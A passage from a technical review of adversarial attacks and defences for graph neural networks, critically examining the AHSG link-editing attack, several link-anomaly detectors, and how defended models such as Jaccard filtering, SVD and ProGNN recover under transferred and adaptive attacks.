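A version of HideNSeek for attributes replaces LEO with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and scores each word in each paper. For words that Metattack added to Cora, the autoencoder's AUROC was about 0.94 at every attack rate from 4% to 16%, while Nettack's co-occurrence rule, which limits which words may appear together, scored between 0.72 and 0.77. Against another attack, RWCS, the autoencoder scored between 0.77 and 0.94 and the co-occurrence rule between 0.52 and 0.63. A trained model can therefore detect added words that look plausible under the co-occurrence rule.

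### Other detectors and what they need to know

LEO has to learn from a graph that already contains false links, whereas Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, start from a clean graph. They train their model, GPR-GAE, to restore that graph from copies with random false links added, one and a half times as many as the original links. When an attacker with full knowledge of the defence used a 50% budget on Cora, a GCN reached 61.3% accuracy with GPR-GAE and 29.3% without it.

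That advantage seems to depend on having a clean graph. In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested GPR-GAE on Cora after Metattack had poisoned the graph with a 25% budget. GPR-GAE reached 56.2% accuracy, barely above a plain GCN's 53.1%. The two tests used different attacks and data splits, but Lee and Park designed their method for evasion, not poisoning.

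KCES, a detector by Jia and colleagues, needs no training. It scores each link by how much removing it changes a quantity in a mathematical bound on the model's error. Metattack shifted these scores upwards on Cora and Pubmed, and pruning the highest-scoring links restored more accuracy than pruning at random. However, a high score does not prove that a link is false, and Jia and colleagues note that high-scoring links in a clean graph are not necessarily harmful.

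Nodes' text can also help reveal an attack. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) filters links by comparing vectors that a language model computes from the linked nodes' text. It reports that this filter is highly effective, whereas similar filters with simpler vectors offer limited protection. *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2024) trains a language model to judge whether two linked nodes are relevant to each other. This comes closer to judging meaning than a degree test does, but it assesses one link at a time and does not show whether the links as a whole have changed a node's class.

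*LoReTTA* (2025) presents an attack on networks that change over time and describes it as undetectable, because four anomaly detectors mostly reached an area under the precision-recall curve of around 0.5. Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC, but under the precision-recall curve it scores roughly the share of links that are false. If the attack's perturbation setting of 0.3 means that three links in ten were false, guessing would score about 0.3. Most of the detectors' results were higher, and one reached 0.83. *LoReTTA* is right, however, that a defender cannot tell from such a score which threshold to use.

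*Feature-Context Consistency* (Bayram and Cordy, 2026) does set a threshold in advance. Its detector looks for injected nodes rather than false links, by testing whether a node's attributes fit the average attributes of its neighbours. It learns this relationship from nodes the operator assumes are legitimate, and flags any node that fits worse than 95% of those nodes. Its AUROC was at least 0.97 against four kinds of injected attacker, on a network of about 153,000 Ethereum wallets and one of about 11,000 Reddit users. But if attackers made up only 0.7% of wallets, the share of known phishing accounts in the Ethereum data, about seven in eight flags would still be false.

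The detector responds to a lack of legitimate neighbours. It caught attackers who copied legitimate attributes but had random surroundings. It did worst against attackers who linked to well-connected legitimate accounts, catching 88% of them on Reddit. When Bayram and Cordy gradually made attackers' surroundings more like those of legitimate nodes, the detection rate fell below 50% once the camouflage made up about 56% of the mixture on Ethereum and 58% on Reddit.

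## AHSG: altering a node's representation while keeping what its class shares

Attacks that pass a degree test or imitate legitimate surroundings control how the graph looks, but not whether its nodes keep their meaning. Yuan and colleagues designed AHSG to control meaning directly, through the vectors that a trained graph neural network computes for the nodes. They assume that one part of each vector, the primary semantics, reflects the node's class, and that the rest, the secondary semantics, matters less to the task. They aim to change the secondary semantics enough to cause errors while leaving the primary semantics unchanged.

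AHSG is an evasion attack. The attacker trains a surrogate, a two-layer GCN, on the clean graph and then

1. takes each node's hidden vector, which is the output of the surrogate's first layer and combines the node's attributes with its neighbours';
2. replaces it with a weighted mix of hidden vectors from the same class, using weights that make the surrogate err;
3. searches for link edits within the budget that make the first layer produce roughly these mixed vectors.

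The attacker edits only links, never attributes, so a node's hidden vector can change only if the average over its neighbourhood changes.

### What the members of a class share

For node $j$ in a given class, Yuan and colleagues write the hidden vector as

$$h_j=d_jP+e_jT_j.$$

All members of the class share the vector $P$, the primary part. The secondary part, $T_j$, may differ from node to node. The numbers $d_j$ and $e_j$ measure how much of each part node $j$ has.

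The idea comes from image classification. *RSG* (Wang, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2021) addresses training sets in which some classes have very few pictures. It estimates the centre of a common class and measures each picture's displacement from it. Ideally, this displacement reflects only things like pose, camera angle and lighting. *RSG* then adds these displacements to pictures of rare classes, which gives the model more varied examples to learn from.

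In case the subtraction left class information in the displacements, Wang and colleagues trained an extra module to judge whether two samples belong to the same class, and used it to remove that information. They also allowed several centres per class, because the members of a class may form separate groups. AHSG has neither safeguard. If half the papers on a subject had hidden vectors near (4, 0) and the other half near (0, 4), an equal mix would be near (2, 2), which resembles neither group and might resemble a different subject.

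AHSG also never computes $P$ or $T_j$. The formula fits any vectors, because one can pick an arbitrary $P$ and call the remainder the secondary part. The assumption is meaningful only if the remainder is unimportant for the class, and no step in the attack checks this.

### Mixing vectors of one class

To build the new vector for node $j$, the attacker gives a weight $\alpha_{jk}$ to each node $k$ of the same class and takes the weighted average. (In the published formula the sum stops at node $j$ itself, apparently a slip.) Substituting the assumed form of $h_k$ gives

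$$\hat h_j=\frac{\sum_k\alpha_{jk}h_k}{\sum_k\alpha_{jk}}=\frac{\sum_k\alpha_{jk}d_k}{\sum_k\alpha_{jk}}\,P+\frac{\sum_k\alpha_{jk}e_kT_k}{\sum_k\alpha_{jk}}.$$

The result is again a multiple of $P$ plus a secondary part, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the primary semantics remain, with a modified coefficient. How well they are preserved depends on how much that coefficient changes.

Suppose $P$ points along the first of two coordinates. Mixing (4, 1) and (4, −1) leaves the first coordinate at 4, whatever the weights. But two nodes of the same class need not have the same amount of $P$, so the table also includes a node at (1, −1). The table's last column shows a model's margin, which is the first coordinate plus twice the second. The model predicts the right class if the margin is positive.

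| Vectors mixed | Weights | Result | Model's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) and (4, −1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| (4, 1) and (4, −1) | −1 and 2 | (4, −3) | −2 |
| (4, 1) and (1, −1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| (4, 1) and (1, −1) | −0.5 and 1.5 | (−0.5, −2) | −4.5 |

The second row shows the attack as Yuan and colleagues intend it. The shared coordinate is intact, and the model errs because it relies too heavily on the other coordinate. In the last row, the shared coordinate has changed sign, so the mix has reversed the primary semantics by the attack's definition.

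Both of these rows use a negative weight. In a two-layer GCN, only a weighted average over neighbours and a linear map follow the hidden layer. A mix with no negative weights therefore contributes no less to the right class's margin than the least helpful vector in it. If every member of a class has a hidden vector that favours the right class, so does every such mix, and the attacker can only weaken the margin. Negative weights remove this lower limit, which pushes the optimisation towards using them. Banning them would rule out the reversal in the last row, but also the successful attack in the second.

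The published method does not ban them. After each step of the optimisation, it resets the weights by the following rule:

- a node with an unknown label gets weight 1 on itself and 0 on every other node, so it keeps its own vector;
- a node with a known label keeps its current weights on nodes with the same known label;
- all other weights become 0.

The rule allows negative weights and weights that sum to nearly zero. With weights of 1 and −0.9, for example, the mix of (4, 1) and (1, −1) is (31, 19), which is far from both.

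Read literally, the rule also excludes most nodes from the mixing. On Cora, all but the 140 labelled papers keep their original vectors. The surrogate's last layer averages over direct neighbours, so the mixing can affect its predictions only for those 140 papers and their neighbours, at most about a quarter of the graph. Yet with a 10% budget, AHSG lowered a GCN's accuracy on 1,000 other papers from 82.3% to 64.6%.

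Edits aimed at labelled papers could do some of this damage as a side effect, because each new link also changes the paper at its other end. Another possibility is that the experiments treated predicted labels as known. Xu and colleagues used predicted labels for test nodes when they evaluated PGD, but Yuan and colleagues don't say whether they did the same. If they did, AHSG mixes each paper with others that the model assigns to the same subject. What each group shares would then depend partly on the model's predictions, and a GCN misclassifies more than one in six of Cora's test papers even before any attack.

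### Choosing the weights

The attacker chooses the weights by minimising

$$\mathcal L_1(\alpha)=-\mathcal L\big(Y,f_2(A,\hat H)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{sim}(H,\hat H).$$

Here $H$ holds the original hidden vectors, $\hat H$ holds the mixed ones, and $f_2$ is the part of the surrogate after the hidden layer. The first term falls as the surrogate's loss rises. The second term penalises moving far from the original vectors, and $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty.

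The signs in the loss are correct only if "sim" is higher for more similar vectors. Yuan and colleagues define it as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. For the distributions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), it is about 0.08. With $\beta=0.2$, the penalty term as printed would be 0 for an unchanged vector and −0.016 for one that changed by this much, so minimising the loss would favour larger changes. Since they describe the term as a limit on the change, they presumably mean the negative of the divergence or another similarity score. KL divergence also applies only to probabilities, so the attacker has to rescale the hidden vectors before comparing them.

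Yuan and colleagues say that the penalty also stops the coefficient of $P$ from becoming too small. It can do so only indirectly, because it compares whole vectors without distinguishing the primary direction from the others. Moving (4, 1) to (4, −2) preserves the first coordinate, which the class shares, while moving it to (1, 1) reduces that coordinate by three quarters. Both moves have length 3, so a penalty based on distance alone would be the same for both. KL divergence would differ between them, but for reasons unrelated to the class.

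Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2 by default, although the attack did the most damage at around 0.1. When $\beta$ is large, the mixed vectors stay so close to the originals that the attacker cannot use the full edit budget. When $\beta$ is small, the vectors move so far that no permitted set of edits can reproduce them. The hidden layer has 128 units by default, and the attack became much weaker with few units, which they attribute to a small layer being unable to hold enough information of either kind. A graph attacked through a surrogate with a large hidden layer still fooled a model with a smaller one.

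### From mixed vectors back to links

The third stage takes its machinery from the PGD attack of Xu and colleagues. Let $S$ be a matrix with a 1 for each pair of nodes whose link the attacker changes and a 0 elsewhere. The edited adjacency matrix is

$$\tilde A=A+C\circ S,$$

where $C$ is 1 for unlinked pairs and −1 for linked ones, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. A 1 in $S$ thus adds a missing link or deletes an existing one. The attacker lists the entries of $S$, one per pair, in a vector $s$, lets them take any value between 0 and 1, and minimises

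$$\mathcal L_2(s)=-\mathrm{sim}\big(f_1(\tilde A,X),\hat H\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i s_i\le\Delta.$$

The function $f_1$ is the surrogate's first layer and $\Delta$ is the edit budget. Here too, "sim" has to mean closeness, because if it were the divergence itself, the attacker would search for the graph whose hidden vectors match the target worst.

Each gradient step may push some values outside the range from 0 to 1, or their sum above the budget. A projection then finds the nearest permitted values:

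$$\Pi(a)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{clip}(a) & \text{if }\sum_i\mathrm{clip}(a_i)\le\Delta,\\[2pt] \mathrm{clip}(a-\mu) & \text{otherwise, with }\mu>0\text{ such that }\sum_i\mathrm{clip}(a_i-\mu)=\Delta.\end{cases}$$

Clipping replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Suppose the budget is one edit and a step produces the values 1.3, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2. After clipping they add up to 2.2, which is over the budget. Subtracting $\mu=0.55$ from each before clipping gives 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, which add up to exactly 1. The attacker finds $\mu$ by bisection, starting with a range that must contain it, testing the midpoint, keeping the half that contains $\mu$, and repeating.

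After 300 such steps, the attacker treats the values as probabilities and draws 20 random sets of edits. In the small example, a draw contains only the first edit 56% of the time, only the second 6%, neither 19% and both 19%. The attacker discards draws with both edits because they exceed the budget. When the probabilities add up to the full budget, at least half of all draws stay within it, so 20 draws almost always include a usable one.

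AHSG keeps the permitted draw that best matches the mixed vectors, whereas Xu and colleagues keep the one that causes the most misclassifications. AHSG does not check whether the model makes errors on the resulting graph. The mixing stage also tests its vectors with the original links in the last layer, but the attacked model uses the edited links in both layers. The final damage can therefore differ from what the attacker calculated when choosing the weights.

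### What an approximate match can lose

Changing links can alter a hidden vector only in certain ways, so the match to the target is only approximate. Take a simplified first layer that computes a plain average, and a node whose own contribution and whose single neighbour's contribution are both (4, 1). Its hidden vector is then (4, 1). Suppose the mixing stage produces the target (4, 0), which preserves all of the shared first coordinate. Linking the node to one that contributes (4, −2) gives exactly (4, 0). If the best candidate contributes (1, −2) instead, the average is (3, 0), which matches the target's secondary coordinate but loses a quarter of the shared one.

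Some targets are unreachable because a mix with negative weights may require negative hidden units, which ReLU prevents in an ordinary GCN. (The coordinates in the examples above can be negative because they run along $P$ and $T$, which are combinations of units.) The third stage can only get as close to such a target as the available neighbours allow. This may prevent the worst reversals, but it also means that the derivation about $P$ describes vectors the attacked graph never produces.

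The candidate that contributes (4, −2) suggests how AHSG could work at its best. It has the full amount of what the class shares, so it probably belongs to the target's class. In the CSBM, linking the two would strengthen the evidence for the target's true class, while the candidate's unusual secondary part would mislead the model. This would also be the most common kind of link in a homophilous graph. But Yuan and colleagues do not report how many of AHSG's edits join nodes of the same class, so how often this happens is unknown.

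### The test on synthetic graphs

The preservation claim therefore has to be tested on the finished graph. Yuan and colleagues did this on CSBM graphs, where the reference classifier is Bayes-optimal. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with the standard link probabilities and weak attributes ($K=0.5$), attacked them, and counted the nodes that the reference classifier got right both before and after the attack.

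The reference classifier was right for 92.4% of nodes on the clean graph and 90.3% after AHSG, a drop of 2.1 percentage points. After the five other attacks, it was right for 77.4% to 83.2% of nodes. PGD caused the smallest drop of the five, at 9.2 points. AHSG also lowered the GCN's accuracy the most, from 72.4% to 58.6%.

An attack that does nothing would score a perfect 92.4% on this measure, so the two results are informative only together. The important figure is the number of nodes that meet Gosch and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example, which requires a correct initial prediction, an unchanged reference answer and a changed prediction. Yuan and colleagues do not report this number, but their percentages imply a minimum.

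Think of 1,000 nodes. The GCN's accuracy fell by 13.8 percentage points, so it went from right to wrong on at least 138 nodes, and on more if the attack accidentally corrected others. The reference classifier was wrong before or after the attack on 97 nodes. Even if all 97 were among the 138, there would be 41 nodes where the GCN went from right to wrong while the reference classifier stayed right. So at least

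$$13.8\%-9.7\%=4.1\%$$

of nodes are truly adversarial. The table applies the same calculation to three of the other attacks.

| Attack | GCN accuracy afterwards | Fall in accuracy | Reference classifier wrong before or after | Minimum truly adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHSG | 58.6% | 13.8 | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| PGD | 60.7% | 11.7 | 16.8% | 0 |
| GradArgmax | 63.2% | 9.2 | 19.8% | 0 |
| Meta-Self | 65.3% | 7.1 | 19.0% | 0 |

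The minimum is also zero for the remaining attacks. None of them lowered accuracy by more than AHSG's 13.8 points, and the reference classifier failed on at least 16.8% of nodes after each attack. A minimum of zero means that the published totals are compatible with an attack having produced no adversarial examples, though it may have produced some.

A less strict count includes every node where the GCN went from right to wrong and the reference classifier did not, even if the reference classifier had the node wrong from the beginning, a case the formal definition excludes. Under AHSG, the reference classifier went from right to wrong on 2.1% of nodes. A change of meaning could explain the GCN's new errors on at most that many nodes, which leaves at least 11.7% of nodes in this count. The minimum is 2.5% for PGD and zero for GradArgmax and Meta-Self, so in principle every error the last two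 caused could be a justified response to changed evidence.

All these minimums assume that the two percentages describe the same nodes. The reference classifier's score covers the whole graph, but researchers often measure a GCN's accuracy on test nodes only. Yuan and colleagues do not report the number of graphs or the edit budget. If they used a single graph, the 4.1% corresponds to 41 nodes, and the figure for a second graph could easily differ by a point or two. The clean result is 2.1 points above the average that Gosch and colleagues measured for the reference classifier at the same $K$.

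### Was it the shared part that preserved the meaning?

AHSG may preserve meaning simply because it spreads its edits over many nodes, not for the reason its design suggests. Gosch and colleagues report about 1,964 links in an average CSBM graph of this size, so a 10% budget would allow 196 edits. At $K=0.5$, one link to the other class is enough to change the most likely class of 11.2% of nodes. If the attacker added 196 links between classes and no two of them shared a node, about 44 of the 392 affected nodes, or 4.4% of the graph, would change class.

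That is less than half of PGD's 9.2%, without any attention to primary semantics. Reaching AHSG's 2.1% would take something more, such as choosing well-connected nodes or adding some links within classes. The calculation is rough because the real budget is unknown, but it gives a reason to check where AHSG places its edits before crediting the result to the mixing formula.

The choice of $K$ also makes large differences between attacks more likely. At $K=3$, where single edits rarely change a node's class, there would be much less room for AHSG to outperform other attacks. Weak attributes also reduce the accuracy of the GCN, which was 20 points below that of the reference classifier on the clean graph. A model that fails to use so much of the evidence probably makes many predictions that an attacker can overturn without changing the correct class.

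Yuan and colleagues' ablation study, which removed parts of AHSG, does not settle the matter. One variant kept the mixing stage but then changed links at random. Another replaced the mixed vectors with random changes and kept the search for matching links. The table shows a GCN's accuracy in percent, supposedly after edits to 10% of the links.

| Version | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
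| No attack | 82.3 | 66.6 | 85.9 |
| Mixing, then random links | 80.9 | 65.5 | 85.2 |
| Random vectors, then matching links | 80.4 | 65.0 | 84.2 |
| Full AHSG | 69.8 | 56.5 | 77.6 |

The bottom row matches the results that Yuan and colleagues report elsewhere for a 5% budget. Their 10% results are 64.6, 52.8 and 73.3. But the row with random links is almost identical to their random baseline at 10%, so they seem to have compared the full attack at a 5% budget with variants at 10%. Correcting this would strengthen the conclusion that AHSG needs both stages, since the gap between the full attack and random links on Cora would grow from 11.1 to 16.3 points.

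But both variants were bound to be weak. Random links make no use of the mixed vectors, so that variant is the same as the random attack. Random vectors give the search a target that there is no particular reason to expect would cause errors. The ablation also measures only accuracy, so it cannot show whether restricting the mixes to one class preserves meaning. A more informative variant would optimise the hidden vectors for damage without that restriction, and would then go through the synthetic test. If its edits changed many more classes than AHSG's, that would be good evidence that the restriction preserves meaning.

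### Why a restricted attack does more damage

AHSG also does the most damage, which is surprising because PGD searches all graphs within the budget for the one with the highest loss, and every graph that AHSG can produce is among them. When the surrogate is the target, a perfect PGD search would reach at least as high a loss as AHSG. Any advantage AHSG has in that case must come from how the two attacks search, or from the fact that a higher loss does not always mean more errors. For instance, making a wrong prediction more confident raises the loss without lowering accuracy.

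The size of the advantage depends on whose PGD results one uses. Xu and colleagues published results for their own attack on Cora at the same four budgets. Those results appear below as accuracy, next to the figures from Yuan and colleagues.

| Share of links edited | PGD (Xu and colleagues) | PGD (Yuan and colleagues) | AHSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.1% | 75.6% | 69.8% |
| 10% | 67.3% | 70.8% | 64.6% |
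| 15% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| 20% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 58.5% |

Yuan and colleagues ran the other attacks with default settings, and in their comparison AHSG leads PGD by about six points at every budget. Against Xu and colleagues' PGD results, the lead is only 1.3 to 2.7 points. The two groups used different GCNs and possibly different test papers, though accuracy without an attack was nearly the same (81.9% and 82.3%). A better-tuned PGD might therefore close most of the six-point gap. Tuning could also close most of the gap in the synthetic test, where the two attacks differed by only 2.1 points in damage. AHSG's much larger lead in preserving meaning on that test is the more distinctive result.

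### Two uses of "low detectability"

Yuan and colleagues write that earlier attacks disrupt primary semantics and therefore have "low defensibility and detectability", but they then credit AHSG in their introduction with "lower defensibility and detectability". Low detectability usually means that an attack is hard to detect, so their criticism of the earlier attacks reads as praise. They probably mean that defenders can easily detect and repair those attacks. The abstract in the conference proceedings, published in December 2025, keeps the wording.

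Neither reading has been tested with a detection experiment. The synthetic test, titled "Semantic Detection", checks whether a node's most likely class has changed when every other label is known. It does not measure whether a defender could find the false links, so an attack could score 90.3% on preservation and still leave hundreds of suspicious ones. This could have been tested on the same attacked graphs with Jo and colleagues' HideNSeek or any other method that ranks links. The claim about defensibility has more support, because Yuan and colleagues ran AHSG against five defended models.

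## How defended models fare

Yuan and colleagues ran AHSG against five models designed to withstand attacks, and in nearly every case it lowered accuracy further than six other attacks did. They base their claim that AHSG has low defensibility on this result. But a defended model can have low accuracy either because the attack did a lot of damage to begin with or because the defence could undo little of it. Only the second would suggest that attacks which preserve meaning are harder to defend against.

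### What each defence relies on

Most defences start from a trace that known attacks leave in the graph. Jaccard filtering assumes that attackers link dissimilar nodes. If $S_u$ is the set of words in paper $u$, it computes

$$J(u,v)=\frac{|S_u\cap S_v|}{|S_u\cup S_v|}$$

for every link and deletes the link if the result is below a threshold. Two papers of 20 words each that share five of them score 5/35, or 0.14. If they share only one word, they score 1/39, or 0.03, and a threshold of 0.05 would remove the link. The filter also removes genuine links between papers with different vocabularies, and it cannot restore a link that an attacker has deleted.

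The SVD defence ignores attributes and uses only the pattern of links. A singular value decomposition writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, from the strongest to the weakest:

$$A=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

The defence keeps only the $r$ strongest patterns. Strong patterns describe groups of nodes that link to one another, and an isolated false link contributes mostly to the weak ones. For example, suppose there are two groups of three papers, each paper links to itself and to the others in its group, and one false link joins the groups. With $r=2$, the false link's weight drops from 1 to 0.57, while the links within each group keep weights between 0.96 and 1.00. With ten papers in each group, the false link's weight would drop to 0.19. The approximation also gives some unlinked pairs a weight, up to 0.21 in the smaller example, so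 it distorts a clean graph too.

ProGNN alternates between training the classifier and learning new link weights. As Mujkanovic and colleagues describe it, the loss for the link weights combines the classification error, the distance from the original graph, and penalties for dense graphs, graphs of high rank, and links between nodes with different attributes. The last two penalties target the same traces of an attack as SVD and Jaccard filtering, respectively.

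RGCN represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of a single vector, and gives less weight to features with high variance when it combines neighbours. This is meant to absorb the effect of an attack, but it can do so only if false links show up as high variance. SimPGCN is designed to preserve the similarity between nodes, according to Yuan and colleagues. That should help when averaging over false neighbours would otherwise pull a paper's vector away from those of papers with similar words.

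GNNGuard, which Yuan and colleagues did not test, filters links by the cosine similarity of the two nodes' vectors. Unlike Jaccard filtering, it repeats the comparison in every layer and smooths the result from one layer to the next, so it can use what the model has learned about the nodes as well as their original words. A learned link score such as LEO could in principle replace cosine similarity.

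All of these except SVD and RGCN depend at least partly on attributes. If AHSG fools the model by linking papers to unusual members of their own class, many of its links should join papers with similar words. A similarity filter should then recover less accuracy than it does under other attacks.

### AHSG at a 10% budget

The table shows percent accuracy before and after AHSG when the attacker changes 10% of the links. ProGNN learns the graph during training, so Yuan and colleagues attacked it before training. They describe all the other tests as evasion attacks.

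| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 82.3 → 64.6 | 66.6 → 52.8 | 85.9 → 73.3 |
| Jaccard | 78.6 → 67.6 | 66.5 → 57.6 | 86.0 → 76.2 |
| SVD | 72.9 → 64.8 | 60.1 → 55.8 | 82.0 → 75.7 |
| SimPGCN | 79.0 → 68.2 | 65.6 → 58.1 | 84.6 → 74.0 |
| RGCN | 80.1 → 65.1 | 61.0 → 53.4 | 85.9 → 75.5 |
| ProGNN (poisoning) | 80.9 → 65.4 | 68.3 → 53.0 | 84.0 → 73.5 |

In Yuan and colleagues' results, AHSG was the strongest attack in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and network, though often by very little. The exception to their claim that AHSG outperforms all other attackers on all datasets was RGCN on Cora-ML, where GradArgmax left an accuracy of 75.4% and AHSG 75.5%. AHSG led the next attack by only 0.1 points against ProGNN on Citeseer and 0.2 points against SVD on Cora-ML. In half of the 18 combinations, AHSG and its nearest rival were less than one point apart.

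With 1,000 test papers, a difference of 0.1 points is one paper. Yuan and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell which of the small leads would remain after retraining. In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) retrained each model ten times on the same attacked graph. The standard deviation for SimPGCN on Cora under their own attack was 2.3 points. If AHSG's results vary by a similar amount, most of its leads on defended models are too small to rank it against its nearest rival. AHSG leads consistently, which is some evidence that it is a strong attack, but the 18 results are not independent because the attacked graphs and test papers overlap.

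The defended models were all more accurate than the plain GCN under AHSG, but on Cora they were all less accurate without an attack. The model with the highest average accuracy therefore depends on how likely an attack is. On Cora, Jaccard filtering lowers accuracy by 3.7 points without an attack and raises it by 3.0 under AHSG, so it improves the average only if the chance of such an attack is above 55%. The threshold is 48% for SimPGCN and 98% for SVD. On Citeseer, Jaccard filtering lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points without an attack and raises it by 4.8 under AHSG, so a 2% chance of attack is enough to justify it.

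Yuan and colleagues tested the defended models only at a 10% budget. They also tested the plain GCN at 5%, 15% and 20%, and AHSG was the strongest attack at every budget on all three networks. Most of the damage came from the first edits. On Citeseer, a 5% budget lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, and the next three steps of 5% lowered it by a further 3.7, 3.3 and 0.8 points. GraD, the closest competitor at 5% and 10%, ran out of memory at the two larger budgets, so AHSG's lead at those budgets is over weaker attacks.

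### How much damage the defences undo

A simple measure of recovery is a defended model's accuracy under an attack minus that of a plain GCN under the same attack. Under AHSG on Cora, Jaccard filtering recovers $67.6-64.6=3.0$ points. Any accuracy a defended model loses on a clean graph lowers this figure by the same amount for every attack, so it does not affect comparisons between attacks.

The next table gives the recovery in percentage points for the five attacks that did substantial damage to a plain GCN on all three networks. A negative number means the defended model did worse than the plain one. ProGNN is missing because its poisoning results have no matching figure for a plain GCN.

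| | GradArgmax | PGD | EpoAtk | GraD | AHSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cora: damage to plain GCN** | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.7 |
| Recovered by Jaccard | −0.4 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Recovered by SVD | −4.3 | −2.2 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Recovered by SimPGCN | −1.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Recovered by RGCN | −2.6 | −3.0 | −1.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Citeseer: damage to plain GCN** | 8.8 | 7.3 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
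| Recovered by Jaccard | 3.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Recovered by SVD | 1.0 | −2.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Recovered by SimPGCN | 0.7 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Recovered by RGCN | −0.2 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Cora-ML: damage to plain GCN** | 11.6 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Recovered by Jaccard | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Recovered by SVD | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Recovered by SimPGCN | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
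| Recovered by RGCN | 1.1 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

On Cora, the damage from AHSG is not especially hard to repair. Jaccard filtering recovers as much under AHSG as under GraD and much more than under EpoAtk, and SimPGCN and RGCN recover more under AHSG than under any other attack. On Cora-ML, however, the damage from AHSG is among the two hardest to repair for three of the four defences. On Citeseer, AHSG usually ranks in the middle.

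Averaged over the 12 cases, the defences recover 0.2 points under GradArgmax, 1.2 under PGD, 2.4 under AHSG, 2.8 under EpoAtk and 3.9 under GraD. The order is the same when recovery is measured as a share of the damage, with 15% under PGD, 17% under AHSG and 29% under GraD. AHSG leaves defended models with the lowest accuracy mainly because it does the most damage, not because its damage is unusually hard to undo.

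The results also give little support to the prediction about similarity filters. Jaccard filtering recovered less than usual under AHSG only on Cora-ML. The filter's rule also has to be adjusted for that dataset, because the attributes are continuous and the Jaccard formula needs a yes or no for each word. Perhaps AHSG creates many links between dissimilar papers after all. Counting how many of its links the filter removed would test this directly.

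These figures also allow a rough test of whether defences recover less under attacks that preserve more meaning. In the test on synthetic graphs, AHSG preserved the most meaning, followed by PGD, GradArgmax, GraD and EpoAtk. Consistent with this idea, the defences recovered more under GraD and EpoAtk than under the other three. The rank correlation between how much meaning an attack preserves and how well it resists the defences is 0.5, but with only five attacks, a random ordering would give a correlation at least that high about 22% of the time. The results on meaning and on defence also come from different graphs.

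Meta-Self lowered the plain GCN's score on Cora by only 1.4 points, but it lowered the Jaccard model's by 5.0 and the SVD model's by 6.4. It is hard to see why filtering links would make nearly harmless edits so much more damaging. Retraining those two models on the attacked graph would explain the difference, since Meta-Self is designed to disrupt training, but Yuan and colleagues mention attacking before training only for ProGNN. If they also retrained the other two, the recovery figures combine the effect of the defence with the effect of retraining.

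### When the attacker knows the defence

Yuan and colleagues chose AHSG's edits using a plain GCN as a surrogate, then gave the resulting graph to each defended model. An attacker who knew about the Jaccard filter would not waste edits on links the filter deletes. Mujkanovic and colleagues studied attackers who know everything, including the defence. They sorted 49 published defences by type and chose seven before running any experiments. The seven included every defence described above except SimPGCN, as well as Soft-Median-GDC and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the attributes and neighbourhoods.

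It took them about half an hour to get a first working attack on Jaccard filtering. SVD took three days, because gradients through the decomposition are very unstable. They solved this by writing the attacked graph as $A+\delta A$ and replacing the low-rank approximation, here $L_r$, with a simpler function while searching for edits:

$$L_r(A+\delta A)\;\approx\;L_r(A)+\delta A\circ W.$$

The matrix $W$ weights each possible edit by how well it fits the strong patterns of the original graph. Edits with high weights are likely to survive the approximation, and links to well-connected nodes were particularly effective. Mujkanovic and colleagues then tested these edits on the full, unmodified defence.

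On Cora-ML, this attack brought the accuracy of the SVD defence below 24% with a budget of only 2%. Under AHSG, with five times that budget, the defence still had an accuracy of 75.7%. The setups differ in training data and tuning, but hardly enough to explain a gap of more than 50 points. The AHSG result shows how well SVD copes with edits meant for another model, and is very little evidence of the worst an attacker could do.

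The other defences also lost much of their apparent robustness. To summarise results over many budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues plot accuracy $c(b)$ against the budget $b$ and measure the area above the accuracy $a$ of a network that ignores links:

$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db,$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal. Beyond that point, an operator would do better to throw the graph away. For single-node attacks they use the whole area under the curve. Adaptive attacks reduced these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a plain GCN. If accuracy fell in a straight line, that would be like reaching the level of the network without links at a budget of 6% instead of 10%.

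Almost half of the defences did worse than a plain GCN against whole-graph attacks, and most of the rest made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings. The defences compared poorly partly because Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the plain GCN, which many papers on defences leave at its default settings. They also tuned the defences to improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy, so the comparison did not favour the plain model.

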